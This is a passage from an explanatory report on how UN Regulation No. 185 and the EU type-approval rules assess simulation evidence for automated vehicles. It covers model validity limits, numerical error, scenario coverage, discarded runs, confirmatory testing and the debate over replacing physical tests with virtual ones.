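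A manufacturer first has to define what the simulation is for. The wording matters when the vehicle's behaviour is open, because a toolchain chosen to show that the vehicle brakes safely behind a car that cuts in does not support the claim that it avoids a collision whichever manoeuvre it performs. The claim in the safety case is usually the broader one.

**Scope and limits.** An amendment dated 10 June 2026, two weeks before the vote, added a paragraph to the global technical regulation that, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, requires manufacturers to document the scope of each toolchain and identify its limitations. Of the requirements, this one helps most with open behaviour, provided that the scope is specific. For example, a scope of "dry motorways at up to 130 km/h" includes a hard lane change, even if the vehicle model stops being accurate at 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration. Stating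 that acceleration limit as well would show that the model is not valid for the manoeuvre.

Some suppliers already document their models in this way. rFpro records the parameter ranges within which each element of its simulator is valid, and its known limitations. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) proposes a handbook for every sensor model to show that the model is credible within the simulator that uses it. It also anticipates similar documents for the rest of the toolchain.

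Manufacturers have to list their assumptions and sources of uncertainty and estimate numerical error, which arises because a computer calculates motion in small time steps. One common way to estimate this error is to halve the step and compare the results. Suppose the smallest distance between two cars is 2.00 m with steps of 0.02 seconds and 1.96 m with steps of 0.01 seconds. If the error is proportional to the step, the 4 cm difference is half the original error. About 4 cm of error therefore remains, and the exact solution of the equations is near 1.92 m.

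Open behaviour can spoil this estimate. If the ego vehicle is close to the point where it switches manoeuvres, the shorter step may turn braking into a lane change, and the smallest distance may jump from 2 m to 6 m. The 4 m difference then doesn't usefully measure numerical error, because the two distances come from different manoeuvres. A manufacturer that reports only an average error over many runs would hide such a jump, even though it is a sign that the result is fragile.

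Manufacturers must review the outcomes of their validation tests and explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. However, they can explain only the discrepancies they find. If every track comparison ended in braking, simulated lane changes were never compared with real ones, and the file can still appear free of discrepancies.

The EU's 2022 type-approval rules have similar credibility requirements. According to Barbedienne and colleagues, some concern the team's experience and others concern proof and traceable documentation. Experienced staff are more likely to notice that a simulated car has cornered harder than its model allows, but this is a weak safeguard across thousands of automated runs.

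London describes the aim of the UN rules as a fully traceable chain of evidence from the simulation to the safety claim. The chain has to include the version of every model and of the driving software, because an update to either can change the manoeuvre. If a supplier replaces the tyre model after validation, the old comparison with track data no longer applies automatically. The same is true if the tyre model stays the same but new driving software changes lanes where the old version braked. This second case is easier to miss because the simulation itself hasn't changed.

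London suspects that the rules set no accuracy threshold because simulation quality is so hard to measure. A working group at the standards body ASAM is trying to develop common metrics. Barbedienne and colleagues consider the EU's requirements a useful baseline, but criticise them as general, qualitative and aimed more at compliance than at scientific rigour.

### Coverage of manoeuvres that nobody expected

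None of the seven passages of Regulation No. 185 that Foretellix quotes requires manufacturers to check after every run whether a model left its validity domain, or to report discarded runs. Neither duty appears in London's account. Manufacturers can therefore document a toolchain's limits thoroughly without having to show that each run stayed within them.

The rules are more helpful on unexpected manoeuvres. For a safety case to count as robust, the tests must reasonably cover foreseeable conditions and events, including conditions at and beyond the edge of the operational design domain (the roads, speeds and weather for which the manufacturer designed the system). An unexpected lane change becomes foreseeable once testers have seen it, so it is hard to argue that the remaining tests may ignore it.

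An annex to the regulation also distinguishes coverage of the scenarios that testers feed into the test from coverage of the abilities that the vehicle demonstrates during it. Suppose a manufacturer runs 50 cut-ins, and the ego vehicle brakes in 40 and changes lanes in 10. The first measurement gives 50 cut-ins, while the second gives 40 demonstrations of braking and 10 of changing lanes. An assessor needs the second to see that there is little evidence for lane changes. Foretellix presents both measurements as compulsory, but the wording it quotes is that coverage "can be measured" in both ways, so a manufacturer might need only the first.

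The authority can also use confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's evidence. Under a European Commission proposal of April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the choice of scenarios depends on the system, its operational design domain and the safety case. The tests may be virtual, but should then stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain. Track tests are not automatic, since the detailed provisions for them apply when the authority conducts or requires such tests.

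Another proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would let assessors point out missing situations, ask for more evidence, and vary starting conditions or parameter ranges. These variations too would have to stay within the toolchain's capabilities, which is sensible because a simulation outside its limits confirms nothing. But this means a crude toolchain limits what the authority can check virtually. If it can't simulate a hard swerve, for example, the authority may have to ask for a track test.

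### The EU's rules and the ISO standards

Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. According to its preamble, one of its purposes is to provide criteria for assessing results from virtual toolchains. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it on 3 March 2026, with effect from 24 March, but left the requirements for virtual toolchains unchanged. The amendment prepares for the approval of cars with automated valet parking in unlimited numbers. Under the small-series scheme that has applied since 2022, a manufacturer can register at most 1,500 vehicles of a type per year in the EU.

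Two of the changes concern open behaviour. The first is a new definition of the system's "tactical function", which now explicitly includes deciding whether to overtake or change lanes, when to begin and how fast to drive. Under EU law, the decision that makes a cut-in test unpredictable is therefore part of the system's function.

The second is a set of test scenarios for valet parking, some of which allow different responses. In one, an object stands or moves beside the car's path. The next step, removing the object, applies only if the car has stopped for it. In another, someone inside the car intervenes, and the system must continue according to a strategy that the manufacturer declared beforehand. Because the manufacturer has committed to that strategy, a departure from it counts as a finding.

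Other scenarios work only if the vehicle under test moves when testers expect it to. To test whether a car gives way when it leaves a parking space, testers must drive another vehicle past just as the car would pull out. If the car sets off two seconds late, the other vehicle has already passed and the run doesn't show whether the car gives way. The amendment leaves the pass and fail criteria to the approval authority, and it would help if the authority decided in advance how to treat such a run.

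Valet parking is also an easy case. The top speed is 30 km/h, from which a car braking at 5 m/s² stops in 7 m, and stopping is nearly always a reasonable response. In a motorway cut-in, the vehicle has more choices and the models can go wrong in more ways. Partly because valet parking is easier, it was a good first exercise in applying the credibility rules. From October 2022, the Dutch vehicle authority, the Commission's research centre and Siemens worked through every step of the EU's framework for a simulated parking system.

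*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) argues that the EU's framework never resolves the uncertainty about how these vehicles behave. The framework limits where they may drive, tests the whole system's behaviour instead of inspecting its parts, and leaves much of the learning until after sale, which makes the public subjects in a continuing experiment. The UN rules are open to the same criticism, since they also rely on monitoring and reporting after deployment. Some learning after sale is unavoidable, because no practical number of tests can rule out a rare manoeuvre. But manufacturers could check validity domains and count discarded runs before any cars are sold, and later monitoring is not a good reason to skip these checks.

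International standards provide part of the method. BSI published *BS ISO 34505:2025*, the British edition of ISO 34505, in June 2025. It covers evaluating scenarios and generating test cases from them. These steps come before the test run, so they cannot determine which manoeuvre the vehicle will perform.

A newer standard, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, covers the simulation itself. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that it qualifies a virtual test environment at three levels: its performance, its development process and the way people use it. The standard can support the evidence for an approval under Regulation No. 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements. For open behaviour, the way people use the environment matters most, because even an excellent simulator gives unusable results outside its limits.

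### Guidance, and the dispute over replacing physical tests

The UN rules state what manufacturers must show but mostly not how to show it, so the same working groups are writing a guidance document. GlobalAutoRegs describes a draft from May 2026 that covers credibility frameworks for simulation, the structure of a safety case and confirmatory testing. The draft offers explanations and examples but creates no new obligations. The guidance could recommend that manufacturers report discarded runs, but requiring them to do so would take an amendment to the regulation.

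The guidance will probably arrive after Regulation No. 185 enters into force. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, about two months later. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) records that some countries wanted to finish early, while others feared that a new timetable would disrupt their national consultations.

A separate debate is whether a manufacturer may submit a virtual test instead of a physical one. The forum has already accepted this for automatic emergency braking in cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2024) lists an amendment that permits virtual testing as an alternative. GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3* (2025) includes France's November 2025 proposal for a general guideline on virtual tests for approval.

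At a workshop in May 2026, most participants preferred to base the general rules on the new regulation for automated driving rather than the braking regulation. GlobalAutoRegs reports that they also agreed to keep virtual testing as an alternative to physical testing. The United Kingdom and the European Commission have since made a joint proposal based on Regulation No. 185, and OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, has presented what it calls a multi-layer approach. According to the latest GlobalAutoRegs report, the participants still have to settle definitions, levels of credibility, uncertainties and safety margins, and the qualifications that authorities and their technical services need. They have proposed another workshop in January.

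The preference for the newer regulation makes sense. In a braking test, the simulated and real runs are easy to compare because they are alike until the system intervenes. Rules written for that situation would not cover a vehicle that slows early or changes lanes.

Regulation No. 185 treats simulation as one of three sources of evidence, so a track test may reveal an error that the simulation missed. That safeguard is lost when a virtual test replaces the physical one. A general rule for replacement therefore needs requirements that the regulation can perhaps omit, above all a numerical safety margin and a check that every run stays within the limits of its models.

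### A lane change in the submitted evidence

Suppose a manufacturer includes the cut-in from the earlier sections in its safety case. It expected the ego vehicle to brake, but in the simulation the vehicle changed lanes, with a peak lateral acceleration of 3.5 m/s², and passed with 2 m to spare. The manufacturer ran the test with the single-track model, then reran it with the double-track model. All its comparisons of simulation with track tests involved braking, and the scenario has no traffic approaching from behind.

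| What the authority examines | First run (single-track model) | Rerun (double-track model) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the peak within the model's limits? | No, 3.5 against 3 m/s² | Yes, 3.5 against 8 m/s² |
| Do the track comparisons include a lane change? | No | No |
| Does the scenario test whether the vehicle waits for a gap? | No | No |
| Is the run evidence of a safe lane change? | No | Not yet |

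The authority can reject the first run because of the documented limits, but only if it sees the peak acceleration. A summary that lists the test as passed would give it no reason to check that figure. For the rerun, it can ask for track data from swerves and for a second scenario with a car coming up in the left-hand lane. Regulation No. 185 supports both requests because it requires assessors to verify that the tests are suitable in terms of "coverage, consistency, and relevance".

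Discarded runs are harder to detect, but a coverage target can reveal them. Suppose the manufacturer plans 100 different cut-ins, sets a coverage target of 95%, and discards every run in which the vehicle changes lanes. If the vehicle always changes lanes in the ten cut-ins with the smallest gaps, those ten will never have a valid result, however often the manufacturer repeats them. Coverage stops at 90%, and the authority can see that the missing results are for the smallest gaps, where the vehicle changes lanes.

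If the vehicle instead has a 10% chance of changing lanes in any run, most of the repeated runs end in braking, and coverage rises to about 99%. The manufacturer meets the target, and the results contain almost no record of the lane changes. This can happen without any intent to hide them, because rerunning an unusable test is ordinary good practice. An authority that wants to detect this should ask how many runs the manufacturer started, how many it discarded, and what the vehicle did in each discarded run.

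The authority could also repeat the cut-in on a track, but with a 10% chance of a lane change in each run, it would most likely see the vehicle brake in a single run. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one lane change, it would need 29 runs, which would take roughly five to seven hours at the pace of the GoMentum tests.
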